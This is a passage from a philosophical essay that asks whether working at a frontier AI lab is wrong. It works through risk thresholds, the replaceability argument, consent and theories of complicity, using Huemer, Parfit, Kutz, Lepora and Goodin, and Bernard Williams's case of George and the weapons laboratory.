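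Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that a constraint protects individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk that each individual has a right to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 6% risk of wrongful death, so you may shoot both. Huemer thinks this leads to absurd choices in war. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer. Destroying a city would certainly kill a million innocent people, but each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so a limit that applies person by person would favour it.

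The skiers' problem arises again with frontier AI, even if the limit applies to each person's risk separately, because every dangerous model endangers the same people. If a lab releases ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, each person faces a total risk of 9.6%. Under a 5% limit, the lab may release any one of the models but not all ten. The sensible response is to judge the lab's whole programme at once.

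It is less clear whether to add up the risks from different labs. Five labs that each impose an independent 6% risk together impose a 26.6% risk, although each is below a 10% limit. Huemer objects that if we count other people's actions, what you may do today could depend on what a stranger did yesterday. That seems acceptable in some cases. If other factories have already filled a river with as much waste as the fish can survive, it would be wrong for a new factory to add even an amount that would normally be allowed. Someone who reasons this way about AI will think that a lab may impose less risk when its rivals are reckless, which is nearly the opposite of what the replaceability argument concludes.

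Huemer would rather reject absolutism. He recommends giving each moral reason a finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability that the reason applies. If killing someone for certain is as bad as losing 100 units of some good, a 5% chance of killing them is as bad as losing 5 units. A person who accepts this can still think killing is much worse than letting die, and can think it permissible to drive to work despite the small risk of killing someone.

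### A lab that causes 5% and prevents 8%

Someone with Huemer's moderate view can't judge the lab by the 27% total alone, because it matters how much of the risk is the lab's own. Suppose the lab has a one in four chance of leading the race and, if it leads, a 20% chance of killing everyone. The lab then causes a 5% risk itself, and its rivals cause the other 22%, down from 30%, so the lab prevents 8 points of risk from others and adds 5 of its own. In a world of eight billion people, rivals would cause 640 million fewer expected deaths, and the lab would cause 400 million.

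A consequentialist would approve of the lab's work because it prevents 240 million more expected deaths than it causes. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing has to give extra weight to the 400 million expected deaths the lab causes. The break-even weight is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. If killing is twice as bad, the lab's 5 points of risk count as 10, which is more than the 8 it prevents.

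Threshold deontologists, who think a constraint gives way when the stakes are high enough, could disagree about this lab, depending on whether they measure the stakes by the number of lives saved or by the ratio of lives saved to lives taken. The table compares it with a much more effective lab that also causes a 5% risk but lowers the total to 10% by preventing 25 percentage points of risk from others.

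| View | Lab that lowers the total to 27% | Lab that lowers the total to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total risk matters | may take part | may take part |
| Never impose more than a 1% risk of killing someone | must stay out | must stay out |
| Killing counts twice as much as failing to prevent a killing | must stay out (10 against 8) | may take part (10 against 25) |
| One may kill only to save 1,000 times as many | must stay out (ratio of 1.6) | must stay out (ratio of 5) |
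| One may kill if the net gain is over a million lives | may take part (240 million) | may take part (1.6 billion) |

An absolutist rejects both labs, and would reject one that lowered the total risk to 6%. Threshold deontologists who set the threshold by the number of lives at stake accept both, because extinction is so bad that almost any reduction in the risk is worth more than a million lives. Their view may be less permissive than the last row suggests, because they usually have in mind an emergency in which breaking the rule will almost certainly avert a disaster, whereas the lab in that row offers a 3% chance of averting one. Someone could hold that a million lives are enough to override the constraint and still deny that a small chance of saving eight billion is enough.

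The calculation also shows how much more careful a lab has to be. If a lab changes the risk only by taking a rival's place at the front, the ratio of the risk it prevents to the risk it causes equals the ratio of the rival's danger to its own. Someone who counts killing as twice as bad as letting die should therefore want the lab to be less than half as dangerous as the company it displaces. The imagined Anthropic employee who put the risk at 15% under Anthropic and 30% under anyone else would be exactly at that threshold.

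This assumes that the lab knows the numbers. If its own risk were 9% instead of 5%, the total would be 31%, and the lab would make things worse even by a consequentialist's standards. Nobody can currently estimate such risks to within a few percentage points. Ben's main complaint was that Neel had missed this kind of worry, that people shouldn't trust their own forecasts when they are using them to justify crossing a moral line. Neel's exception requires people to allow for their overconfidence, but an overconfident person will probably not allow enough.

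### When the same people are in danger either way

The usual examples of constraints involve killing one person to benefit others, as when a surgeon cuts up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five patients. But each person alive faces a 30% risk without the lab and a 27% risk with it, so the lab doesn't benefit one group at the expense of another.

The philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that a normally wrong act can be permissible when it replaces a permissible act that would harm the same person more. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people, and you may turn it onto a side track where it will kill one man instead. You could also stop it by pushing that man in front of it, in which case he would lose a leg but survive. Normally you may not use someone like that. But since you would otherwise be allowed to turn the trolley and kill him, Kamm thinks you may push him, because it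 is better for him.

Her principle gives the lab only limited support. The lesser harm replaces something that *you* could permissibly have done to the man, whereas the lab's 5% risk replaces risks that other companies would impose. If the objection is sound, those companies have no right to impose them. Her reasoning does still count it in an act's favour that the victim would be better off. This makes the lab's behaviour easier to defend than the organ thief's, though it may still be wrong.

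The fact that others would impose a harm anyway may not be enough to justify imposing it. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander mentions a Twitter poll on whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. The prisoners would be in the camp either way, and they would suffer less, but most people still feel that there is something badly wrong with taking the job. Alexander concludes that supporters of the more responsible labs aren't breaking a moral constraint, mainly because so many people already support AI companies that the norm against it has broken down. He admits that the same reasoning would justify becoming a guard.

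The lab has a better defence than the guard, because the guard hurts people on purpose and the lab is trying not to. Many deontologists think it far worse to intend harm than to cause it as a foreseen side effect, which is how they distinguish bombing civilians from bombing a weapons factory near some houses. The lab doesn't break a constraint against intentional killing. An objection to its work therefore has to rest on a constraint against recklessness, which a drunk driver breaks without intending to hit anyone. Whether an act is reckless depends partly on how good the reasons for it are. A driver may speed, within limits, to get a dying child to hospital, but not to get to dinner on time.

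The lab might also kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose its AI is equally likely to kill everyone whether the rivals' AI would have been deadly or harmless. Then 30% of the lab's 5 percentage points of risk, or 1.5 points, fall in worlds where everyone would have died anyway. The other 3.5 points are the chance that the lab kills people who would have lived, while the chance that it saves everyone is 6.5%. The figures would favor the lab more if some worlds are dangerous whoever builds AI, because more of the people it killed would then have died anyway. But the lab is still doing more than taking somebody else's place as long as it could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

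### Whether people would agree to it

Contractualists think that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, so they may naturally think that nobody could reasonably complain about a lab that makes everyone safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute among them about risk. Some say people should judge a rule in advance, by the prospects it gives them, which gives each person a reason to prefer a 27% risk to a 30% risk. Others say people should judge it by what actually happens to them. On that view, people whom the lab kills in a world where its rivals would have been harmless would have about as strong a complaint as anyone could have.

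Judging risks by their outcomes would seem to rule out ordinary activities like driving, since anyone killed by a car could reject the rule that allowed the driver on the road. Judging them in advance seems more sensible, for AI as well. But what people would accept in advance depends on the alternatives. Bob may prefer one shot that will probably miss to a crowd of determined murderers, but he would much rather that everyone put their guns down. If a company asked people to choose between a 27% and a 30% risk of death, they would choose 27%, but many would probably say no if asked whether any company should run such a risk.

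The lab can answer that it can't offer people a world without the race. This is a good answer to the charge that it has picked the wrong option, but people who prefer the lesser danger still haven't consented to it. A shopkeeper may prefer paying a polite gangster to paying a violent one without having agreed to pay protection money.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a stricter test. He thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes, since drivers endanger each other, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and governments require driving tests and insurance. Frontier AI does worse, because a few companies decide how much risk everybody bears and their shareholders get an unusually large part of the gains. A defender could say that everyone is better off with the lab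 in the race than without it. But Hansson's test applies to the whole system, and people who would be better off without the race could still object to that system.

Nobody could get individual consent from eight billion people, and a rule that required it would give every person a veto over roads and power stations. People would also give different answers, since a woman dying of a disease that AI might cure could reasonably accept more risk than the parents of a newborn. Societies usually handle this by letting governments decide on everyone's behalf. A law that set an acceptable level of risk and licensed labs to work within it would give the labs a kind of collective permission, though a government could consent only for its own citizens, and the risk also falls on people in other countries.

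Ben thought that a lab might be close to acceptable without such a law, or at least only "morally murky". Its leaders would have to announce loudly that they were building a potential doomsday machine, and campaign seriously for the government to shut down the whole industry, including their own lab. He also considered a company that never developed or released frontier capabilities, whose staff promised never to do so elsewhere, and which used its work to make people aware of the danger.

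Neel took these exceptions to mean that he and Ben were now "just arguing over price". Another participant, Ryan, said that a public warning is more like asking for consent than just offering evidence that the lab's plan is good, because the lab tells society what it is doing and gives society a chance to stop it. Neel found this reasonable and was happy to hold Anthropic to a similar standard. But he pointed out that governments often fail to act, and that their actions often don't reflect what informed people want.

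A man who tells his neighbours he is going to store explosives in his flat, and hears nothing back, should not take their silence as permission. Still, the warning gives them a chance to call the police, and since he gives something up by warning them, it is more believable that he would stop if they asked. Anthropic's warnings have become much more public since the argument on LessWrong, and Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He still does not meet Ben's condition, because he considers stopping AI development undesirable as well as infeasible.

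### Whether sincere belief is an excuse

A lab whose leaders think their models are harmless seems less guilty than one whose leaders expect a one in ten chance of disaster. TFD builds on this in *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, arguing that working for a frontier lab can break a constraint only if the person believes the lab is likely to cause great harm. TFD adds that critics who use their own estimate of the danger are complaining that the person has made a factual mistake, and should say so. In TFD's comparison, a guest who deliberately smashes a glass breaks the rule against destroying the host's things, but a guest who drops one does not.

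One commenter objected that "thou shalt not kill" is useful to a community because it is short and clear, and that it loses its value if everyone may interpret it for themselves. Another argued that a rule is supposed to override people's calculations, so it must bind even people who disagree about the facts. TFD answered that hardly anyone applies even the rule against killing literally. People drive without thinking of themselves as killers, because they take the rule to forbid only intentional and unjustified killing.

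TFD is right that belief affects how much we should blame someone, but intention is too narrow a test. The guest who drops a glass did nothing wrong if it slipped, but something fairly wrong if he was juggling with it, even though he didn't mean to break it in either case. The test should be whether he was taking reasonable care, which includes finding out what might go wrong. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug is innocent if the factory mislabelled the bottle, but not if she didn't read the label, however sincerely she believed it was the right drug.

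How much people have to find out about the risks they impose depends on how much harm they could do and how much power they have sought. Nobody expects a driver to study engineering before going to the shops, but an airline has to inspect its planes. People who set out to build the most powerful technology in the world have chosen work in which their mistakes could kill everyone, and they have plenty of money to spend on checking. If they dismiss the danger without testing their models thoroughly or listening to well-informed critics, they are to blame for their ignorance. If they investigate honestly and still conclude that the risk is negligible, they may be wrong without being reckless.

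This excuse isn't available to most of the people who make the replaceability argument, because they say they believe in the danger. In 2015, as the philosopher Torres notes, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Leaders like him have to rely on a different belief, that their own lab reduces the total risk. They have the same duty to investigate that belief, but they are badly placed to do it alone because they would lose money and status if it were false. A lab that makes this defense ought to publish its estimate of how much risk it adds and removes, so that people with nothing to gain can check it.

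Someone could also accept every fact about the danger and sincerely believe, as Neel does, that no constraint applies. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral mistake excuses anyone. Harman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that ignorance of basic moral principles is no excuse, while others think a person deserves some credit for doing what she believes is right. If Harman is correct and Ben's rule is sound, a lab that acted on Neel's argument would be in the wrong even if its leaders had thought about it carefully and got all their numbers right.

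## How much an employee shares in what the lab does

A lab can do wrong without every one of its employees doing wrong. An engineer who improves one small part of a training run has two natural excuses: her part is too small to matter, and somebody else would do it if she left. People often treat these as one excuse by saying "it makes no difference", but the first is much weaker than the second.

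### Beans and bullets

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined both excuses in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His best-known example, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises, involves a hundred bandits and a hundred villagers. Each villager has 100 baked beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one plate, each has robbed somebody of a meal. If every bandit instead takes a single bean from each plate, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that nobody would notice one missing bean.

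Glover answers with his principle of divisibility. When many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if his effect on any one victim is too small to notice. The 100 bandits steal 10,000 beans, so each has stolen 100 beans, which is one lunch, no matter how he collected them.

Tiny risks add up in the same way. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a reactor part will fail on a given day and cause a catastrophe. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such parts each, they would run that risk a million times every ten days. An AI engineer can't dismiss her effect on the risk of extinction just because it is very small.

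But the principle of divisibility doesn't cover replacement. If one of the hundred bandits stays home and a hundred-and-first takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. Glover, who takes a consequentialist view of these cases, thinks an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. So he agrees with the replaceability argument when replacement is complete and the act has no other effects.

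Glover thinks such cases are rarer than they look. If the reserve bandit turns up only 60% of the time, a bandit who stays at home saves an average of 40 beans. An engineer whom the lab would only partly replace is in the same position. Acts can also have effects that spiral, as when a political party loses a few votes, looks hopeless, and so loses more. A resignation might do the same by making the next one easier. Glover also considers what would happen if everybody believed that harmful-looking acts are fine when they make no difference. People would use bad arguments to persuade themselves that terrible acts made no difference. A consequentialist might then have to hope that few people ever hear of the principle, which makes it awkward to use in public.

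In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shot made a difference to whether he died. If we count only the difference that each person made, neither did anything wrong, which Parfit finds absurd.

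He needs some limit on who belongs to the group, since the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. So he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y.

Parfit's rule works well against a lab that excuses itself by pointing to its rivals. If two labs each release an AI that would have killed everyone by itself, neither is innocent just because the other did it too. The rule works less well against an engineer who points to the next applicant, because that applicant hasn't done anything. Suppose X shoots someone while Y stands by, ready to shoot if X doesn't. X alone couldn't have prevented the death, so the smallest group that could have prevented it has to include Y, who never fired. It is strange to explain why X is a murderer by including Y, and stranger still if Y is one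 of several hundred job applicants.

Parfit also thinks that replacement matters a great deal when people are doing good. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If a fifth person is ready to take your place on the platform, you should save the ten. So a critic of the labs who relies on Parfit has to accept that a killer who isn't needed still does wrong, even though a rescuer who isn't needed has no reason to join in.

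One of Parfit's examples may even help the labs' case. X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life by doing something that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer. Someone who joins a lab because she believes its rivals have already doomed everybody could see herself as Y, but few people at the labs believe this. If the chance of disaster without her lab is 30%, people would probably survive without it, whereas the poisoned man was certain to die.

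### Taking part and contributing

Christopher Kutz has a simpler explanation of why a replaceable person can be guilty. He considers the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which hundreds of planes dropped the bombs that caused a firestorm. The city would have burned even if one crew had been ill that night. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) still holds every participant accountable, because each intentionally took part in the raid.

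Kutz calls the state of mind that matters a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If I buy the wine for a picnic and you buy the cheese, each of us can say "we had a picnic", although neither of us made one alone. The same goes for a wrong. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* quotes Kutz's Complicity Principle, which holds that I am accountable for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make". This conflicts with two ideas that most of us grow up with, according to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. One is that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and the other is that I am accountable only if I could control it.

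Kutz expects employees to deny that they share their employer's aims. He describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike this, but Kutz thinks he is complicit because he keeps working with the company. Another of his characters, Miriam, has pacifist leanings and does research in a university lab with Defense Department money. Her results will probably end up in weapons. She says "I only work in the lab", and Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

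Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology. Kutz says Miriam can't sustain her story in her own mind, but some people are very good at deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation that created it. This seems a better test, because people can't pass it just by being good at rationalising. A pretraining researcher who says she only does interesting mathematics fails it, since the lab wouldn't employ her if the mathematics didn't make its models more powerful.

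Other philosophers insist that complicity requires a causal contribution. Gardner asks how I could be complicit in a wrong I have no influence over. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice must perform an action that contributes to the wrong.

This mostly doesn't help replaceable employees, because a person can contribute to something without making a difference to it. If I bring a cake to a party and you have a spare in your car, the guests still eat my cake. Likewise, an engineer's code helps to run the model even if the next applicant would have written something just as good. She can argue that, being replaceable, she didn't make the world worse, but she still helped to build the model.

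Kutz later moved closer to his critics. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), he still argues that someone can be an accomplice to a crime without causing any of it, but he accepts that the help must have had the potential to cause something. The dispute now matters mainly for people whose work doesn't obviously contribute to the danger.

### A scale of complicity

Complicity comes in degrees. A man who lends a murderer a gun is more complicit than one who sells him lunch. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give the most detailed way to measure it. Their minimum standard is that a person voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong, and knows, or should know, both that she is contributing and that the other person is acting wrongly. She needn't share the wrongdoer's aims or join in, just as someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's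 project without becoming a Scout.

Above that minimum, four things determine how much she is to blame.

- *B* is how bad the main wrong is.
- *R* is how responsible she is for her contribution, which depends on whether she acted freely and what she knew or should have known.
- *C* is how much she contributes, and how essentially.
- *P* is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula:

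blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *P*)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but doesn't act freely, so *R* and the blame are both zero. A helper who dislikes the whole plan has a *P* of zero but still bears the blame from the first part of the formula.

Replaceability affects only *C*. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution central if, judged in advance, it would be necessary for the wrong in a large share of the ways things might go, weighted by how likely each is. If four marksmen in a firing squad all hit the prisoner's heart, none of their shots turned out to be necessary, but each would have been if the other guns had jammed. Similarly, an engineer whom the lab could replace six times out of ten is less central than one it couldn't replace at all, but her contribution is not zero. Because being replaceable doesn't reduce *R* or *P*, someone who loves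 the project is still to blame for loving it, if it is wrong, even if she could be replaced tomorrow.

The next table applies the scale to four jobs, on the assumption that the lab does wrong by building models that put everyone in serious danger. *B* is the same for all four because the people in these jobs work on the same models.

| Role | What she knows | What she contributes | Whether she shares the purpose |
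|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Usually a lot, since colleagues discuss the danger openly | A great deal, and directly | Usually |
| Alignment researcher | As much as anyone | Little if she only finds faults, more if her work makes models fit to sell | Partly, though she may want the lab to slow down |
| Policy officer | Enough, even without technical training | Nothing to the model, but perhaps a lot to the lab's freedom to build it | Depends on what she lobbies for |
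| Outside evaluator paid by the lab | A lot about the model, less about the lab's plans | Little, unless the lab needs her approval | Usually not |

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* and *R* are both 1. A keen pretraining researcher with a *C* of 0.5 and a *P* of 0.8 scores 1.3. A colleague who does the same work purely for the salary has a *P* of zero and scores 0.5. An alignment researcher with a *C* of 0.2 and a *P* of 0.1 scores 0.3.

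"Complicity" may be too mild a word for the keen pretraining researcher. Lepora and Goodin treat people who carry out a wrong together as joint wrongdoers, which is worse than being accomplices. The getaway driver in a bank robbery is one of the robbers, even though he never enters the bank. If the wrong is creating a dangerous model, the people who train it are doing the wrong themselves. Lepora and Goodin also distinguish those who make a plan from those who follow it. Two scientists working on a nuclear bomb are both complicit, but not equally, if one helped design the whole project and the other does a technical job to somebody else's specification. An ordinary pretraining researcher is closer to the scientist following a specification, and a founder is closer to the one who helped design the project.

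An employee's responsibility depends partly on what they know. If Coxon is right that Anthropic's staff understand the danger better than OpenAI's, they are also more responsible for what they contribute. The difference is probably small, though, because Lepora and Goodin also hold people responsible for what they could and should have found out. An OpenAI engineer could learn about the danger by reading what her own chief executive has said.

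A policy officer doesn't work on models but may affect the risk more than most engineers do. Suppose that her lab causes a 5% risk of extinction, that a proposed law would halve it, and that her lobbying cuts the law's chance of passing from 30% to 20%. She has added a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, or 20 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion. If she instead raises the law's chance from 20% to 30%, she removes the same amount. An applicant can learn very little about her likely effect from the job title, so she should find out which laws the company wants her to support.

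An outside evaluator contributes, if at all, by helping the lab release its models. She makes things safer if she reports a serious fault and the lab fixes it, but she adds to the danger if the lab uses her report to reassure customers about a model she barely had time to test. Her fee gives her a reason to keep the lab happy, though it doesn't by itself make her complicit. She is in a much better position if she can publish her findings without the lab's permission.

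### Where the theories disagree about an alignment researcher

A researcher who studies whether models hide their real aims might think the lab is moving too fast and say so. Under Kutz's principle, she is still accountable for what the lab does, even if she works only on safety, because she intentionally does her part in the lab's work.

She could answer that her project is to make AI safe, which is a different project from building it. That answer would be convincing at an independent institute. It is less convincing inside a lab because, under the plan Marks described, models align their successors, so alignment research is part of how the lab intends to build more powerful models.

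Lepora and Goodin would judge her by what her research does. If it finds faults and leads the lab to delay or cancel dangerous models, she contributes nothing to the danger and isn't complicit in it, even though she is a full member of staff. If the lab can sell a model only because her research made it reliable enough, she has knowingly contributed, even if she wishes everyone would slow down. They think Kutz confuses taking part in something with contributing to it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would go further than Kutz. He blames people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, even if they neither intend it nor succeed in contributing anything.

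Kutz's view seems too harsh on a researcher whose only work is finding faults. If one airman on the Dresden raid had come along solely to steer his squadron's bombs away from the hospitals, and had saved some patients, it would be odd to blame him for the firestorm just because he was in the plane. Kutz can reply that everyone who takes part is accountable in some form, but that what each person has to answer for depends on his position. That makes his view more reasonable, but less useful to a researcher deciding whether to take the job.

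His view better explains what she would owe people afterwards. If a lab's model killed a thousand people, we would expect the alignment team to face the families and explain what went wrong, even if the team's work had prevented more deaths. A stranger who had followed the lab in the newspapers would not owe them this. And a researcher who says "we" about the lab's successes can hardly avoid saying it about a disaster.

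The two theories also disagree about the outside evaluator, but this time Lepora and Goodin's is the stricter one. It would count her as complicit if she knowingly helped the lab to release a dangerous model. The other theory asks whether she takes part in the lab's project, which is harder to say of her because she hasn't joined the lab.

### Lending a lab credibility

An employee can contribute to a lab through her reputation, even if her research produces nothing useful. When a respected safety researcher joins, other careful people may conclude that the lab is a decent place to work, and customers and politicians may worry a little less about its models.

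Lepora and Goodin's scheme can account for this. In their view, condoning a wrong or keeping company with the wrongdoer isn't complicity if it has no effect, but it becomes complicity once it helps the wrong to continue. For example, condoning a practice today can help to keep it going tomorrow.

Replaceability is a poor excuse here, because the next applicant may write equally good code without having the same reputation. The harm from attracting other workers could also be large compared with the good a researcher does. In the earlier example, a careful safety researcher removed 6.4 units of risk after allowing for her likely replacement, and a capabilities worker added 5. If her presence attracts one such worker who would otherwise have left AI, her net benefit falls to 1.4 units. If it attracts two, she adds 3.6 units of risk overall.

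She can reduce the effect by being frank, as Carlsmith was when he joined Anthropic and as Hubinger and Marks were after Coxon resigned. But criticism from inside can also help a lab's reputation, because a company that lets its staff criticize it looks unusually honest. Someone might read Carlsmith's criticisms and think that Anthropic must be all right if it hires people like him. It is hard to know which effect is bigger. A researcher who is worried about this should probably say publicly what she wants the lab to stop doing, since a specific demand is less likely to improve the lab's reputation than general concern.

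Evaluators also lend the lab credibility, and for some evaluators that is most of what the lab is paying for. A statement that an independent team has tested a model suggests the testing was thorough. If the team had only a few days and limited access, the statement may reassure people more than the tests justify. The evaluator can largely solve this by publishing what she couldn't check.

### "If we don't sell, others will"

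Governments and companies that export weapons have long defended themselves much as the labs do. They say that if they refuse to supply a brutal regime, a rival will, so refusing would lose jobs and influence without saving anybody. In Glover's paper, a scientist reasons the same way about his own job. He would prefer that nobody worked on chemical weapons, but he takes a job in the weapons lab because someone else would take it if he didn't.

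As with jobs, the replacement may be incomplete. If a country refuses to sell 1,000 missiles and a rival supplies only 700, the refusal keeps 300 missiles out of the war. The rival's missiles may also be less accurate, which could mean fewer deaths or more, depending on what the regime targets. A sale by a respectable democracy may also give the regime a kind of approval that a sale by a notorious arms dealer wouldn't.

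An arms exporter often has better grounds than a frontier lab for claiming that someone else would do it anyway. Many countries already have rifles and missiles, so a buyer can go elsewhere this year, while a frontier lab can't know how soon a rival would have matched its work. But an exporter that knows the buyer will massacre civilians is in a worse moral position, because it is helping someone who kills on purpose. A frontier lab's employees contribute at most to recklessness, though on an enormous scale.

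In the arms trade, the buyer usually does the main wrong and the exporter is an accomplice. But if a model escapes human control, no buyer needs to have done anything wicked, because the lab itself made the danger. A frontier lab that compares itself to an arms exporter therefore slightly understates its own responsibility.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the United Nations adopted in 2013, forbids a member state to authorise an arms sale if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide or crimes against humanity, even if the buyer could get them from someone else. Even a consequentialist could support such a rule, because exporters profit from believing that their refusal would be pointless, and Glover's worry about bad arguments applies to them as much as to anyone.

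### What if the lab is doing nothing wrong?

An employee can be complicit only if the lab is doing something wrong. If it is permissible for the lab to build frontier AI, perhaps because doing so lowers the total risk, then a pretraining researcher is no more an accomplice than a nurse who assists at a risky but justified operation. Lepora and Goodin would agree, since they think the badness of helping derives from the badness of what one helps with. If that badness, *B*, is zero, so is the first part of their formula. The second part, *R* × *P*, doesn't contain *B*, so taken literally, an employee would still count as blameworthy for enthusiasm about a harmless project. They must mean that only a *wrongful* purpose counts, in which case *P* is zero too.

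This objection is correct, so proving that an employee takes part isn't enough to show that she does wrong. But even if building AI is permissible, that doesn't make everything else a lab does permissible. OpenAI once had agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it, and a lawyer who knowingly drafted them was complicit in silencing people. A manager who hides a failed safety test can't defend himself by saying that the company lowers the total risk.

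Employees who think their own lab is acting wrongly can't use the defence either. They would have to argue that their contribution is justified even though the lab's conduct isn't. Lepora and Goodin, who draw on experience of emergency medicine in war zones, think an aid group can be right, on balance, to let a warlord take some of its supplies if it must do so to feed people who would otherwise starve. But they think the group should admit that it is contributing to a wrong, and not plead that its intentions are pure. Mellema is stricter and thinks that contributing to a wrong is always blameworthy.

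The third premise of the objection to working at a frontier lab is that working there is taking part. This is true of a pretraining researcher on any of these theories, and of many alignment researchers on some of them. The second premise is that taking part is wrong *whatever* other people would do. If Lepora and Goodin are right, this premise is too strong, because complicity is only a reason against taking the job, and enough good can outweigh it. An alignment researcher may be able to show that her own work does that much good. This would be much harder for a pretraining researcher who believes the lab is acting wrongly, because the work she would have to point to is the work that makes the models dangerous.

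## Integrity, clean hands and dirty hands

An employee may conclude that the good she does at a lab outweighs her share in its wrongs, and still feel that *she* should not be doing this work. In *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) tried to explain why such a feeling deserves respect, using a case very close to the replaceability argument.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no scruples and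 would probably push the research faster. He admits that he wants George to have the job partly because this rival alarms him.

Utilitarians, the consequentialists who judge outcomes by people's happiness, think it is obvious that George should accept. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, but he spends only a sentence saying so. He objects mainly to how utilitarians reach their answers, even when those answers are right. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks utilitarians are probably right that Jim should do it, but he denies that this is obvious or that Jim could find it out by asking only the questions a utilitarian asks.

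Those questions leave out who does what. Consequentialists are committed to what Williams calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams accepts that if Jim refuses, the captives' relatives can truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have *made* the deaths happen, because the soldier who fires has intentions of his own. The captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Similarly, a careless AI company could not blame its carelessness on a careful company that closed.

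Williams also thinks utilitarians misdescribe George's opposition to the weapons. They count it as one of many satisfactions, to be added up with everyone else's and dropped if the total goes against it. For Williams, though, some commitments are what a person's life is about. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2019) gives the example of a father whose son needs little attention. If he cared about children in general, he might spend more time on other people's, but his commitment is to his own child. Williams's objection goes beyond the misery George would feel in the weapons laboratory. He thinks that a man who gives up his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans change the sum no longer acts on convictions at all, and he calls the demand that George do this an attack on his integrity.

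### How consequentialists can reply

George's convictions may not favour refusing. If he wants a world without chemical weapons, he gets closer to it by taking the job and keeping the keener chemist out. A vegetarian who took a job in an abattoir to slow down the line would still care about animals. Williams could answer that George is also committed to not developing such weapons himself, but a consequentialist will ask why the people who might be gassed should care about that. Williams comes close to conceding this point when he writes that George's wife has some reason to be interested in George's integrity, while the captives, "quite properly", have no interest in Jim's. The billions of people whom AI might kill seem more like the captives than like George's wife.

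Integrity is also no guide to which commitments are worth having. An engineer who has dreamed since childhood of building superintelligence would betray her deepest project by stopping, but that is hardly a reason to continue. Williams himself says that his argument does not by itself solve practical dilemmas.

Some consequentialists distinguish what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. Perhaps the world goes better if chemists refuse weapons jobs without weighing the consequences, even though a few would do more good by accepting. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replies that these consequentialists must call George's refusal wrong while being glad that he is the kind of man who refuses. Williams finds this tension very great, but it may be bearable. We want doctors who hate giving up on a patient, even though we know that they will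 sometimes keep trying for too long.

A consequentialist who wants George to refuse the job can point to side effects, such as the damage to his character or the example he sets. Williams thinks neither helps, because by utilitarian standards guilt about doing the best thing is irrational and should carry little or no weight, and George is too obscure for anyone to copy. But AI researchers are not always obscure. Coxon reached a huge audience when he resigned, so a consequentialist may have a better reason to refuse an AI job publicly than George had to refuse his.

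### How an AI job differs from George's

George would reduce harm by working slowly. Suppose the keen chemist would complete ten weapons projects in a year and George only four, so there would be six fewer if George took the job. A frontier lab aims to lead, so it hires engineers it expects to work faster than whoever would otherwise take the job. To reduce harm by taking the job, as George would, an engineer would have to make the technology less dangerous while making it arrive at least as soon. George therefore has a stronger version of the replaceability argument than most capabilities staff have, but Williams still thinks he should turn the job down.

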